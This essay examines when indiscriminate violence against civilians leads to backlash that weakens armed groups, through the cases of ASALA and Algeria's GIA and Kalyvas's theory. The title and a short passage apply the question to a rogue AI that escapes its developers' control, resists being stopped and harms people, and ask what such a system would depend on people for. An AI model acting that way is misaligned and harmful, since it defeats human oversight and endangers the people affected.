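# Backlash against indiscriminate violence: when harming civilians brings down an armed group, and whether it would stop a rogue AI

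## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Backlash, in the study of terrorism and civil war, is a reaction to an armed group's violence that leaves the group worse off. Sympathisers stop giving it money, recruits or shelter, or stop keeping quiet about it, or its enemies multiply and begin to act. A common, stronger claim is that a group which kills civilians indiscriminately will tend to destroy itself in this way. By the same reasoning, people would unite and stop an AI system that escaped its developers' control and began hurting them. Whether that follows depends on what backlash did to armed groups in the past and what those groups needed to survive.

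The Armenian Secret Army for the Liberation of Armenia (ASALA) is about the cleanest example available, though not a very clean one. *Sudden desistance from terrorism* (Dugan, Huang and colleagues, 2008) traces its rise and collapse. ASALA began its attacks in 1975, and wanted Turkey to recognise the genocide of 1915, pay reparations and give back the Armenians' ancestral land. In 1981 it carried out 46 attacks. That September four of its members seized the Turkish consulate in Paris, and the following spring some 5,000 French Armenians held a demonstration where ASALA flags and badges were openly displayed. On 15 July 1983, one of its bombs went off early beside the Turkish Airlines counter at Orly airport, outside Paris. It killed eight people, only two of them Turkish, and wounded more than fifty. French Armenian circles that had sympathised with ASALA now criticised it openly, and a faction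 broke away. The French government arrested dozens of Armenian activists, and by 1988 the group had effectively disintegrated.

On this account, the bomb ended the group. That may be right, but it depends on several assumptions that need to be checked separately, some of which are implied by the wording and easy to miss.

### Whom the violence hits, and whom the group needs

Violence is indiscriminate when the attacker picks victims by place or group membership, regardless of what they have done individually. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas uses a similar definition in *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* (2004). Violence is selective when the attacker targets particular people for what it believes they have done, such as informing, even if that belief is false, as when a group shoots an innocent man on a neighbour's malicious tip. The distinction does not depend on cruelty or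 the number of dead. It matters because people can hope to stay safe from selective violence by behaving as the group wants, but that does not protect them from a bomb in a departure hall.

Some violence falls between selective and indiscriminate. ASALA's rival, the Justice Commandos of the Armenian Genocide (JCAG), typically sent a gunman on foot to fire into a Turkish official's car. These attacks killed few bystanders and were far more discriminating than the one at Orly. But the diplomats were shot for representing Turkey, not for anything in particular they had done, so the killings weren't quite selective either.

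In the 2004 article, Kalyvas argues that indiscriminate violence backfires under certain conditions, not always, though he thinks those conditions are common. Kalyvas (2012), in *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*, names one of them: indiscriminate violence tends to drive civilians to seek protection from the rival side, provided there is a rival able to offer it. Without such a rival, frightened civilians may have nowhere to go. General statements of the claim usually leave out this condition.

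A group's constituency is the population it claims to fight for, which for ASALA meant Armenians, especially those in the diaspora. Dependence is the degree to which a group needs something that others can withhold, and a group does not necessarily depend on its constituency to survive. ASALA needed the diaspora's money, but it also needed training, patrons and a place for its offices. For those it relied on Palestinian organisations and on bases in Lebanon, which Armenians in Paris could not take away by turning against the group.

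Implosion is collapse from within, through splits, purges and desertion. Backlash can cause it, but so can a bad leader. Insiders said that ASALA's leader, Hagop Hagopian, withheld food and identity papers from his own fighters and executed members for desertion.

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not authorise and resists being stopped. It might have no constituency and still depend on people for something, so it is especially important here to distinguish having a constituency from depending on people.

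### What "terrorism" leaves out

Much of the statistical evidence concerns "terrorism" rather than indiscriminate violence as such, and the two overlap less than one might expect. The political scientist Page Fortna compared rebel groups that used terrorism with groups that did not. She defined terrorism as "a systematic campaign of indiscriminate violence against public civilian targets to influence a wider ..." (quoted in Slate, 2015).

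Nearly every phrase in that definition excludes some kind of violence. A single massacre is not a systematic campaign. Killing suspected informers, however brutally, is not indiscriminate. Bombing barracks is excluded because the targets are not civilian, and raids on people in their homes probably are too, depending on how one reads "public". The last clause perhaps excludes the most, because a group that slaughters a village to loot it, empty it or punish the villagers is not trying to influence a wider audience. A rebel army can therefore commit atrocities and still count as non-terrorist. When Fortna finds that terrorist rebels won less often, she is comparing them with other violent groups, many of which killed civilians for other purposes.

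Audrey Kurth Cronin, a historian of how terrorist campaigns end, defines terrorism differently, as symbolic political violence by non-state actors that deliberately targets non-combatants. In the *Roundtable on Audrey Kurth Cronin. How Terrorism Ends* by Alterman, Abrahms and colleagues (2011), a set of reviews with a reply from Cronin, the historian Richard English objected that many of the groups in her book attacked soldiers as often as civilians. If a group bombs a building meaning to kill both, he argued, it seems odd to call only some of the dead victims of terrorism. Cronin stood by her definition, under which the 1983 bombing of the US Marine headquarters in Beirut was not technically terrorism. The definition matters because a group that mixes its targets may provoke less revulsion than one that kills only civilians, and whether such groups are included in the sample will affect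 the result.

### Backlash as one ending among several

*How Terrorism Ends* (Cronin 2009) draws on a database of 457 groups active since 1968 and several dozen case studies to identify six ways terrorist campaigns end. The group may lose its leader (decapitation), negotiate, succeed, fail, succumb to repression, or turn into something else, such as a criminal gang or a full insurgency (reorientation). Cronin treats backlash as a form of failure, in a chapter titled "Failure: imploding, provoking a backlash, or becoming marginalized".

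In a summary for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Cronin describes two ways that groups fail: they implode, or they lose popular support and find it hard to operate. She writes that groups classically lose support through their own "targeting errors". Her example is Egyptian Islamic Jihad, which met widespread revulsion in 1993 before the Egyptian government gutted it. Its leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later led al-Qaeda, and Cronin reads his 2005 letter to the group's commander in Iraq, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, as an echo of that experience. Zawahiri had seen his own group lose support, and he evidently took the danger seriously.

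Max Abrahms, a political scientist who argues that attacks on civilians are politically self-defeating, reports in the roundtable that Cronin considers backlash against gory violence arguably "the most common" way for groups to leave terrorism. Only the quoted words are hers, and the claim fits poorly with what she says elsewhere. In the Combating Terrorism Center piece, she objects to ranking endings by frequency. Leonard Weinberg and Arie Perliger had made a table that gave each of 232 groups a single cause of ending, and she thought it misleading because most endings have several causes at once. Her own categories overlap on purpose, and some groups appear in more than one chapter. In the same piece, she classifies Algeria's Armed Islamic Group under reorientation, though many people would name it first as a group brought down by its own atrocities. A count of campaigns ended by backlash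 therefore depends heavily on who classifies them, and "the most common" shouldn't carry much weight.

### Three outcomes and two routes

Losing popularity, failing to win and ceasing to exist are different outcomes, but writers often treat them as the same. *How Terrorism Ends* (2010), Abrahms's Middle East Quarterly review of Cronin's 2009 book, uses the Real IRA's 1998 bombing of Omagh and the 2005 attacks in Amman, which killed sixty people, as examples of how terrorism ends. Abrahms writes that local support for al-Qaeda and its affiliates fell dramatically throughout Jordan after the Amman attacks. That is a loss of popularity in one country. Al-Qaeda still existed when he wrote the review five years later, and Cronin's book was partly about how to end it.

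Failing to win is even weaker evidence, because nearly all groups fail. By Cronin's count, only about 5 per cent achieved their aims by their own standards. To show that massacring civilians kept a group from power, one would need to know how similar groups fared without a massacre. A group can also fail politically without weakening as an organisation. Abrahms and Cronin both accept that attacks may damage the cause while raising the attackers' membership, morale and cohesion.

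A group's collapse after an atrocity is evidence of backlash only if we compare it with how long such groups usually last. Terrorist groups last about eight years on average, according to Cronin, so most of those that commit an atrocity will be gone within a decade or so whatever the public thinks of it.

Backlash can harm an armed group in two ways. One is loss of support, when people stop giving the group recruits, money, shelter, information or silence. The other is mobilised opposition, when people, rival groups or governments take new action against it because of its violence. The two often occur together, as when a villager who had kept quiet about the rebels runs to the army for protection and tells it what he knows.

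But a group may be exposed to one route and nearly immune to the other. Colombia's FARC, which Cronin lists among the groups that moved into crime, could use cocaine money to buy much of what it would otherwise have had to ask villagers for. The villagers' contempt would therefore hurt it less, although an army could still attack it. Another group might live on its neighbours' charity and already face the full force of the state. Fresh outrage would add little to the state's effort (Cronin remarks that it is harder to think of states that have not used repression against terrorism than of states that have), but it could end the charity the group needs to survive.

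Someone also has to organise public anger to turn it into mobilised opposition. When the Egyptian Islamic Group attacked foreign tourists at Luxor, it hoped for a crackdown that would turn Egyptians against the government. According to START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, the government instead stressed that killing guests was un-Islamic, and joined the Muslim Brotherhood in supporting the public's revulsion.

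### Four questions to ask of any case

Anyone who says that a group's indiscriminate violence brought it down is answering yes to three questions. Applying the lesson to another kind of actor raises a fourth.

1. Did the violence cause a reaction?
2. Did the reaction remove something the group needed, or strengthen its enemies?
3. Did that produce the decline, rather than follow it?
4. Would it hold for an actor with different needs?

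ASALA shows how hard it can be to establish that a backlash occurred and what caused it, even in a favourable case. There was certainly a reaction after the Orly attack, but it is less certain how much of it was due to the attack. By the early 1980s ASALA was also extorting money from Armenian businesses and attacking other Armenians, and Dugan and colleagues think that this too turned the diaspora against it. Some of the harshest testimony they quote comes from Monte Melkonian, who led the breakaway faction and had a strong motive to describe his old comrades as finished.

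There is decent evidence that the reaction deprived ASALA of money it needed, because the group had no rich patron among the Armenian parties and lived partly on donations. The evidence that policing hurt it is thinner. France had been openly sympathetic to the Armenian cause, and losing that sympathy must have hurt. But only two or three of the fifty-odd activists the French government arrested had any involvement with ASALA, which shows that a large, visible crackdown can still miss the group.

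The main difficulty with the Orly explanation is timing. ASALA's attacks peaked at 46 in 1981 and fell to 25 in 1982, the year before Orly. In June 1982 Israel invaded Lebanon, and ASALA lost its base in Beirut. Dugan and colleagues tested the Orly explanation with a Cox proportional hazards model, a statistical method that estimates how the chance of another attack at any moment (the "hazard") changes with circumstances. They let the yearly trend differ before and after the bombing. Other things equal, their coefficients imply that the hazard rose by about 11 per cent a year before Orly and fell by about 34 per cent a year after it. But they got nearly identical results when they used the loss of the Lebanese bases as the turning point, so the model fits a military explanation just as well. They have sensible reasons for preferring Orly, but those reasons come from the history, not the model.

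A group may turn to indiscriminate violence because it is already in decline. In a review of research on civil wars, Kalyvas describes work on Angola in which armed groups abused civilians more as they lost territory. The suggested reason is that a group losing ground tries to frighten civilians out of deserting it en masse. He also argues that indiscriminate violence takes fewer resources than selective violence, which requires information about who did what, so groups short of resources and information are more likely to use it. Either way, atrocities and collapse would appear together in the record even if the atrocities had done the group no harm. Evidence for backlash therefore has to show how the violence weakened the group, for example that donations fell after an attack or that people who had kept quiet began to inform.

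The Armenian case includes a group with different needs from ASALA's. JCAG had solid finances and disciplined gunmen, had carried out no attack like ASALA's at Orly, and had lost no bases, yet it too had stopped attacking by the end of 1986. Dugan and colleagues explain this by spillover: the diaspora, disgusted by ASALA, turned against Armenian terrorism in general. START reached the same conclusion. This is plausible, though JCAG's attacks had already dropped from fifteen in 1980 to one in 1981, well before the diaspora's disgust with ASALA. If the explanation is right, it depends on JCAG's position as the armed wing of the Armenian Revolutionary Federation, an old political party with deep roots in the diaspora. The party had founded JCAG largely to avoid losing young radicals to ASALA, and once the diaspora no longer wanted violence, the party had little reason to continue the attacks.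 So JCAG could be well funded and well run and still depend, through the party, on what ordinary Armenians thought. An armed group without such a parent might have carried on. For a rogue AI, we would have to work out separately what the system needs and who could refuse to provide it.

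## How killing civilians can weaken the group that does it

Armed groups kill some civilians to control the rest. A group that relies on a village for food and silence wants everyone there to believe that helping the army is more dangerous than refusing to. If it shoots only informers, villagers who keep quiet are safe. Kalyvas argues in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) that indiscriminate violence takes away this safety. A villager who may be killed whatever he does has little reason to obey, and he has good reason to switch sides if the other side can protect him.

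Kalyvas quotes a German report from the occupied Soviet Union on how an ordinary citizen might reason. Staying with the Germans would mean being killed sooner or later, either by them or by the returning Soviets, but "if I join the partisans, I shall probably save myself".

People's beliefs about how a group chose its victims matter more than how it actually chose them. A group can shoot isolated people at random, pretend it had reasons, and get the benefits of selective violence for as long as the neighbours believe it. A carefully targeted killing can also have the effects of indiscriminate violence if it looks random to everyone who hears of it.

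### When the argument holds

Kalyvas proposes, "Indiscriminate violence is counterproductive in civil war." He calls this a conjecture because researchers lacked controlled comparisons of what happened with and without such violence. In his full argument, the proposition holds only under certain conditions.

One assumption of the theory is that the killers want people to obey. It covers groups that are trying to control a population, not those that want to expel, exterminate or loot it. A militia that wants to empty a valley loses nothing when the inhabitants decide that obeying won't protect them.

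The most important condition for a backlash is that a rival can protect civilians. In October 1941 German troops burned two villages in northern Greece, Ano Kerdilia and Kato Kerdilia, and shot all 207 of their men in reprisal for an attack by a small new partisan group. Men from the surrounding villages then formed militias to keep the partisans out, and handed a few of them to the Germans. A woman whose uncle had led the partisans told Kalyvas that the Kerdilia villagers would have skinned him alive. The Germans were still carrying out reprisals in Greece in 1943 and 1944, but these no longer worked, because the partisans had become strong enough to shelter civilians and punish people who helped the occupier. The comparison is fairly neat because the occupier and its method were the same, but by 1944 Germany was also losing the war, which gave Greeks another reason to side with the partisans.

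The protection also has to last. An army that sweeps through a village and leaves exposes anyone who helped it to reprisals. In Bangladesh in 1971, a pro-Pakistani volunteer guided an army column to a rebel hideout and came home to find his three sons dead and his daughter kidnapped.

Most of the examples in the book concern governments and occupiers, since rebels who live among villagers usually know whom to kill. When the argument is applied to armed groups, the roles switch, and the government protects villagers from rebel killings by posting garrisons or arming the villagers. The reasoning still works reasonably well, but there is less evidence for it, and villagers may have good reason to fear the government too. Kalyvas expects rebels to kill indiscriminately where they lack information: in cities the government holds, against villages that have set up militias, or after losing their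 local network, as he thinks happened in Algeria in 1997.

His best example of rebels provoking a backlash comes from the Chinese Civil War. Communist rebels assassinated members of the gentry, the local landowning elite, merely for belonging to it. Rival gentry families formed a temporary coalition against the rebels, and their reprisals eventually halted the Communist peasant movement. The gentry could retaliate because, unlike tenant farmers, they were organised and could easily find out whom to attack.

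### A worked example

A villager caught between a rebel group and an army can stay neutral or resist the rebels by joining a local militia. The risks in this table are invented.

| Situation | Yearly risk of death if neutral | Yearly risk of death if resisting | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebels kill selectively, army protects the militia | 1% | 10% | Stay neutral |
| Rebels kill indiscriminately, army protects the militia | 10% | 6% | Join the militia |
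| Rebels kill indiscriminately, nobody protects those who resist | 10% | 12% | Submit |

When the rebels kill selectively, joining the militia makes a man a target, even with the army's support, while a neutral villager dies only through a mistake or a malicious tip. Once the rebels start bombing markets and raiding whole villages, the neutral villager's risk of death rises tenfold, to 10 per cent a year. The militiaman's risk falls to 6 per cent because the rebels now spread their attacks over everyone, and he has a rifle, comrades and some warning. Joining would still be safer if his risk were 9 per cent, so the result doesn't depend on that fall. Over five years, the chance of dying is about 41 per cent for the neutral villager and about 27 per cent for the militiaman.

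If nobody protects those who resist, the rebels kill neutral villagers at the same rate but face no backlash. People who care only about survival submit, although this lowers their risk of being killed only from 12 to 10 per cent. A man whose family the rebels have killed may well accept the extra risk of resisting. Kalyvas agrees that anger and the desire for revenge make people more willing to take risks, but he thinks they lead to armed resistance only where an organisation makes it possible.

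Kalyvas and Kocher (2007), in *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?*, compare the same two risks for people deciding whether to join a rebellion. Earlier theorists had treated rebellion as a collective action problem, in which everyone would benefit from victory, so each person would rather stay at home and let others take the risk. This assumes that staying at home is fairly safe. To test that assumption, Kalyvas and Kocher used records from the Phoenix Program, an American-backed campaign in Vietnam to kill, jail or win over members of the Vietcong's organisation one by one. Although the campaign put unusual effort into picking the right people, they estimate that the risk to people outside the organisation approached the risk to those inside it. Their data cover a particular group of people rather than the whole population, and they don't claim that war always evens out the risks.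 But their estimate makes the second row of the table somewhat more plausible.

### What the group loses

Information is probably the most dangerous thing for a rebel group to lose. Kalyvas notes that between 1942 and 1944, betrayal from within did more damage to the French resistance than German action did. Rebels survive against stronger armies by hiding among civilians, so they lose their cover when villagers start talking to the army. They also lose their own informants, which affects whom they kill next.

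A massacre can start a spiral in which the group loses information and kills less selectively. After a group massacres people in a village it suspects, survivors and neighbours may avoid its agents or take what they know to the army. The group then knows less about who is working against it, and as Kalyvas writes, "one cannot discriminate without the information to discriminate". It still wants to frighten collaborators, so it uses cruder criteria, such as killing whoever lives near the site of an ambush. More of its victims are then people who had done nothing or had even been on its side, and more survivors conclude that loyalty won't protect them.

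Many armed actors escape the spiral or never enter it. Kalyvas predicts that they gradually move from indiscriminate to selective violence as they see that indiscriminate violence hurts their own side. The Chinese Communist Party forbade indiscriminate killing after its experience with the gentry. Even the German army in Greece, after killing more than 1,300 villagers in December 1943, told its commanders to look for the actual perpetrators first, although they never fully carried out the order.

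Research in the 2012 review by Kalyvas more directly challenges the claim that indiscriminate violence cuts off the information an armed group needs. Gonzalo Vargas found that paramilitaries in the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja got their information mainly from guerrilla defectors, so they didn't need civilians to talk. Rex Douglass argued from Vietnamese data that a credible threat of random attack could make civilians inform. In his data, communities that told the government more suffered more selective violence and less indiscriminate violence. But his evidence concerns a government with overwhelming resources, and a rebel group on the run would find it harder to use the same threat.

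The group may also lose recruits and money. A young man who joins the militia is one recruit fewer for the rebels and one more armed opponent. If donations stop, the group may find another source of funds, or it may turn to extortion, as ASALA did with Armenian businesses, and make more enemies. START's *Loss of external popular support can hasten the demise of a VEO* (2012), a short review of research on violent extremist organisations, describes how the decline can reinforce itself as former members help the government, others leave, the group goes into hiding, and the isolated remainder make worse decisions. START rates the evidence for this as anecdotal only, because the studies had not separated loss of support from other causes of decline.

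A group can lose supporters without becoming less violent. In *Rebel Tactics*, the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita models rebels who choose between open warfare and irregular tactics. In the model, successful counterinsurgency can increase irregular violence because it exposes the rebels' weakness and leaves fewer people willing to fight for them. Irregular tactics include ambushing soldiers as well as bombing civilians, so the model doesn't imply that a shrinking group will turn to attacking civilians.

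Killing civilians can also split the group. Members who object may leave, as ASALA's dissidents did after Orly, and they know names and hiding places. Leaders who can't tell which followers are informing may suspect them all. In the Philippines, Communist rebels killed hundreds of their own members and supporters between 1986 and 1988 out of fear of informers. Kalyvas mentions the purge as an example of that fear and doesn't trace it to attacks on civilians, so it shows only how destructive such suspicion can be.

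The government may also be able to use more force. Officials who want to send in troops usually have to worry about voters, courts and foreign governments. Kalyvas thinks the spread of human rights norms has made indiscriminate violence riskier, since it can now bring bad publicity and even outside intervention, as it did in Kosovo. Those norms will protect a rebel group less if it has just massacred civilians, because fewer people at home or abroad will object when the government attacks it.

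Max Abrahms makes a different argument, about bargaining, in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006). He uses an idea from social psychology, that people infer what someone wants from the effects of his actions. A group may demand only independence for one province, but if it blows up apartment buildings, the people living in them will conclude that it wants to kill them or destroy their society. They will then see no point in concessions, because none would satisfy an enemy with such aims. In one of his cases, many Russians were prepared to compromise over Chechnya after the first war there, but came to support a second war after the apartment bombings of September 1999, which they blamed on Chechens.

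This argument is attractive because it doesn't require the group to depend on its victims or on anyone who sympathises with them. But a government might also refuse to bargain because it doesn't want to reward terrorism, whatever it thinks the group is after. The public's inference may also be correct, since groups with extreme aims may be more willing to use extreme methods. The harm to the group that Abrahms describes is political, so it doesn't necessarily weaken the group as an organisation.

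### Why the violence might pay

Kalyvas argues that armed actors use indiscriminate violence, even where it harms them, mainly because it takes few resources. They save those resources immediately, before the backlash comes. Other writers think the violence can benefit those who use it.

In *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), the political scientists Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter describe provocation, in which a group attacks in the hope that the government will retaliate against the people the group wants to recruit. This reverses the roles in the worked example again, so that the government makes neutrality dangerous and the rebels offer protection. Bueno de Mesquita and Eric Dickson, in *The Propaganda of the Deed* (2007), add that people who are unsure whether the government cares about them learn from its response. A careful search for the culprits may reassure them, while a brutal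 sweep through their district suggests that it doesn't care. The sweep may also wreck the local economy, leaving them with less to lose by fighting.

Provocation can fail in several ways. The government may kill or arrest only the group's members, which angers no one else. It may respond brutally and win anyway. Armed leftists in Argentina set out to provoke the army, and Kalyvas notes that they were right about the army's capacity for terror, but the army destroyed them too and left the population with nowhere to turn. People may also blame the group for starting the violence. After French resistance fighters fled the town of Saint-Amand in June 1944 and left it to face reprisals, one inhabitant complained that they had ordered the drinks and left the townspeople to pay the bill.

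Polo and González, in *The Power to Resist*, try to explain why some insurgent groups risk using terrorism and others don't. Nearly half of the groups active between 1970 and 2011 never used it. Polo and González expect terrorism to win support when the government has a history of indiscriminate repression, and when the group's constituency already dislikes the people the group attacks. They also expect groups to resort to terrorism after heavy battlefield losses, but only if they expect to gain support from it. After such losses, groups most need new fighters and can no longer attract them by running schools or clinics. Monthly data on rebel attacks and a separate analysis of the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria fit these predictions. Like Fortna, though, Polo and González leave out killings meant to punish collaborators or drive people away.

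The second circumstance is an important limit on Kalyvas's argument. A rebel group that bombs a rival ethnic group's market may not need anything from the people who shop there. The bombing will still make enemies, but the rebels' own supporters can keep feeding and hiding them, and some may think more highly of them.

Outbidding is another possible advantage, also on Kydd and Walter's list. When several groups compete for the same supporters, each can use violence to show that it is the most committed, which may attract donors and recruits. JCAG and ASALA competed for young radicals in somewhat this way. Outbidding works only while supporters admire the violence, and many French Armenians no longer did after Orly.

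Indiscriminate violence may also frighten people into obeying when they have no way to fight back or escape, as in the third row of the table. A study of Athenians under German terror, published by a group of Greek psychiatrists in 1947, reported that the daily expectation of an unknown misfortune had paralysed most of them. Kalyvas accepts that random violence may work for a dictator, but thinks it much less likely to work in a civil war, because people can turn to another side.

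### What an observer would see

These accounts predict different behaviour after an attack, and someone studying a particular war could look for it.

| Account | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Protection | People near a garrison or militia inform and enlist against the killers; people in undefended villages mostly don't |
| Spiral of lost information | The group hears less from civilians, and then kills more people with no link to its enemies |
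| Inference of extreme aims | The target public thinks the group wants more than it demands, and turns against negotiation |
| Provocation | The group attacks where the government has a record of reprisals, and gains recruits after the reprisal |
| Outbidding | Attacks increase as rival groups appear, and recruits and money go to the more violent ones |
| Fear | People keep paying and keep quiet, then stop soon after someone else takes control |

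More than one of these can be true at once. The same bombing may bring a group recruits in one district and informers against it in another, and a national total could hide both effects. Polo and González expect a losing group to attack civilians as a deliberate bid for support, while in the spiral it attacks them because it no longer knows whom to target. Both predict atrocities by groups in trouble, so timing alone wouldn't distinguish them. An observer would also need to know whether the group gained fighters afterwards and how it picked its victims.

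While armed men are nearby, public shows of support are a poor guide to which side civilians will help. It is more useful to know whom they warn about an ambush. Kalyvas quotes an American account of Hiep Hoa, in South Vietnam, where a farmer might attend a Vietcong rally at midnight and vote the next morning while a government official watched. The Vietcong would report that 90 per cent of the villagers backed the revolution, and the village chief would report that more than 95 per cent had voted, almost all for anti-Communists.

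The best test of the protection argument would compare villages that suffered similar massacres by the same group, some with a garrison nearby and some without. If the villages without a garrison turned on the group just as readily, anger would be a better explanation than the need for protection.

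## Testing the claim on Algeria's Armed Islamic Group

In the spring of 1994 the Armed Islamic Group (GIA, from its French name) was the leading rebel force in Algeria. Ten years later it had almost disappeared. During that decade its men killed civilians in markets, at fake checkpoints and in their homes. Algerians turned on the group, and this did much to destroy it. But the largest massacres came after many commanders and villages had already deserted the GIA, and by then the Algerian government was also much stronger. People still dispute who carried out some of the killings.

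### How the GIA came to lead the rebellion

The war began with a cancelled election. In December 1991 the Islamic Salvation Front (FIS), a broad Islamist party, won 188 of the 430 seats in parliament in the first round of voting. The generals called off the second round in January 1992, then banned the party and sent thousands of its supporters to desert camps. Some of those who escaped arrest took up arms. Other militants who had never believed in elections, some of them veterans of the war in Afghanistan, founded the GIA that autumn. In *Fratricidal Rebels*, which traces the feuds that followed, Hafez (2017) writes that the GIA regarded democracy as heresy and everyone who worked for the state as an apostate, so it had no interest in a settlement that would bring the FIS back into politics.

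In May 1994 several prominent FIS figures, including the preachers Muhammad Said and Abderrazak Rejjam, joined the GIA anyway, as did the leader of another armed group. The enlarged GIA declared itself the only legitimate organisation for jihad in Algeria and told all other fighters to join. FIS commanders in the east and west refused, and in July they formed the Islamic Salvation Army (AIS) under Madani Mezraq, largely to stop the GIA from absorbing their party. The AIS wanted a negotiated return to elections. It said it attacked only the security forces and officials involved in the coup. But MERIP, an American research organisation, reported at the end of 1994 that the AIS had also burned schools and carried out assassinations, and that it often cooperated with the GIA in the field.

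The GIA at first killed mostly soldiers and policemen. In 1993 it added government officials, then opposition politicians, foreigners, journalists and intellectuals. From 1995, Hafez writes, its victims were mainly civilians who died in bombings or in attacks on villages, markets and cafés. Shooting journalists for their profession is a borderline case of indiscriminate violence, as killing the Turkish diplomats was, but bombing a market is clearly indiscriminate.

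For a long time there was little sign of a backlash. By late 1994 the GIA had murdered a popular singer and set off car bombs on busy streets in Algiers, and its men had raped and killed women. Yet MERIP found that this had not driven people to support the government. Civilians had formed self-defence groups only in a few villages in Kabylia, a mostly Berber region. The army's conduct helps to explain this. Soldiers tortured suspects and shot them without trial, and death squads took revenge on people they picked at random. A young man in a poor suburb of Algiers had little reason to think the army would protect him from the GIA, so an important condition for backlash was missing.

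### The rebels fall out

The GIA's first clear losses came from within the rebel movement. In the spring of 1995 Mezraq published letters condemning attacks on civilians. The GIA gave the AIS's leaders a month to repent and join it, and in June it authorised the killing of FIS leaders who kept speaking for the Islamist movement. By early July Rejjam and another of the FIS men who had joined the GIA in 1994 had left with their followers, accusing the group of justifying the killing of innocent people.

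In November 1995 the GIA executed Rejjam and Said. It first denied this, then released a two-hour film in which a prisoner confessed that Said and others had plotted to replace the GIA's leader, Djamel Zitouni. The GIA killed the prisoner the next day. On 4 January 1996 it declared war on the AIS.

Local commanders began to leave the GIA with their men. One was Mustapha Karatali, who led a militia around Larbaa, south of Algiers. He refused an order to attack the families of policemen and soldiers. Zitouni then tried to move other units into his area, and Karatali accused him of massacring the relatives of his men at fake checkpoints. Karatali seems to have changed sides, since *Islamist De-Radicalization in Algeria* (Ashour 2008) mentions a Mustafa Kertali, evidently the same man, as a former AIS commander in central Algeria. In July 1996, men led by another defector, Ali Benhadjar, ambushed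 and killed Zitouni.

Antar Zouabri took over a shrinking organisation. Ashour reports that the AIS gained territory from the GIA in 1996 and 1997, mainly because the GIA had alienated its allied militias and potential sympathisers. The AIS had to fight for the territory in only a few cases. By 1997 the GIA had split into at least seven factions, according to a leaked report by the Algerian security services, though they had an interest in saying so.

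### The village massacres

Hafez counts at least 76 massacres between November 1996 and July 2001, 42 of them in 1997. Most took place in villages near Algiers or to the west of it, within the GIA's areas of operation. Other counts are far higher. Ashour puts the number for 1997 alone at more than 300, and cites researchers who documented 642 massacres from 1992 to 1998, counting any incident that killed more than five civilians. Hafez's count helps date the worst period, but it shouldn't be taken as the total number of attacks.

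The best-known massacre happened at Bentalha, a village south of Algiers, on the night of 22 September 1997. Officials put the death toll at 89, while hospital sources and survivors put it at 417. *Killing the Survivors* (Ghanem 2017) draws on almost two years of fieldwork to reconstruct what led up to the massacre. Bentalha had voted for the FIS, and the GIA effectively took control there in 1994 or 1995. It collected taxes, settled disputes and organised help for the poor. Ghanem writes that the government had deliberately left such places to the GIA, expecting the inhabitants to tire of it. After about three years, the people of Bentalha did tire of the group. They stopped helping it and formed a militia, as the security forces became more visible in the area. About 150 armed men then attacked the village for six hours. Two local women, relatives of a dead GIA fighter, came with them carrying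 lists of families to kill.

Ghanem reads this as an attempt to retake a strategic village and punish it for changing sides. A survivor gave Amnesty International a somewhat different account in 1997. He said the villagers had asked the authorities for weapons and had been waiting for them, and they fought back by throwing stones from the roofs. The authorities armed them only after the massacre. So the militia may have been little more than a plan in September 1997, at least in that survivor's part of the village. Either way, the villagers had apparently sided with the government before it was ready to protect them.

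Days later, on 1 October 1997, the AIS began a unilateral ceasefire. It had been talking to the army for months and had won few concessions, but Mezraq said the jihad was about to "be buried by its own sons". Many Algerians did not distinguish between the AIS and the GIA, and the AIS's commander in the east complained that the killers were using his organisation as cover. The AIS also couldn't protect its own fighters' families, some of whom had died at Bentalha. Its men helped to clear the GIA from the mountains around Jijel, with the army's support.

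In 1998 Hassan Hattab led away much of what remained of the GIA, and his faction became the Salafist Group for Preaching and Combat (GSPC). CISAC's *Groupe Islamique Armé*, a profile from a Stanford University research centre, attributes the split to a dispute over attacks on civilians, which Hattab reportedly feared were driving away the rebels' supporters. The government began to offer amnesty in 1999, and more men left. Zouabri died in 2002. In 2004 police killed or arrested several of the remaining leaders and the GIA reportedly stopped operating, though Ashour dates its destruction to 2005.

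### How many fighters, and how many opponents

Nobody has a reliable count of the GIA. Hafez collects the main estimates, and the table adds MERIP's observation about militias.

| Force | 1994–95 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| GIA | 2,000–5,000 | 5,000–6,800 in 1998–2001, most of them GSPC men |
| AIS | 4,000–8,000 | 4,800–6,000 in 1998–2001 |
| Army | about 140,000 | not given |
| Pro-government militias | a few villages in late 1994 | about 150,000 in 1997 |

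The GIA seems to grow in the table only because Hafez counts GSPC fighters as GIA members. He takes his lower figure from a range of estimates for the GSPC published in 2008. His higher figure is the top of that range plus about 800 GIA men who surrendered around the start of 2000. The figures therefore can't show how many fighters still followed Zouabri after the split.

The early figures are also fairly uncertain. MERIP considered the GIA much stronger than the AIS in 1994, but these estimates make it smaller. The difference may be partly due to experience, since the GIA had more veterans of Afghanistan. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of a few thousand GIA fighters at the group's peak.

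Mundy (2010), in *Representation, civil war and humanitarian intervention*, puts the militias at several hundred thousand by the late 1990s. That is thirty militiamen for each GIA fighter, even using the higher estimate of the GIA's size in 1994–95, although the militias were spread over the whole country and faced other groups too.

But the number of militiamen doesn't measure public anger directly. Amnesty International reported that the authorities handed out weapons and encouraged villagers to organise, which a government can do for its own reasons. People may also have joined because the state expected it of them or because a neighbouring village had a militia. The militias' growth from almost nothing in 1994 is good evidence of mobilised opposition, but we can't tell from it how much of that opposition the GIA's violence caused.

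### Which came first

The GIA's collapse began before the massacres of 1997, so the massacres don't explain it. Rejjam took his men out in 1995, and Zitouni was dead four months before the earliest massacre on Hafez's list. By then the AIS was already gaining ground. The GIA's earlier attacks on civilians, from 1993 to 1996, are a plausible cause of the defections. Karatali cited an order to attack policemen's families, and Rejjam had objected to the killing of innocent people.

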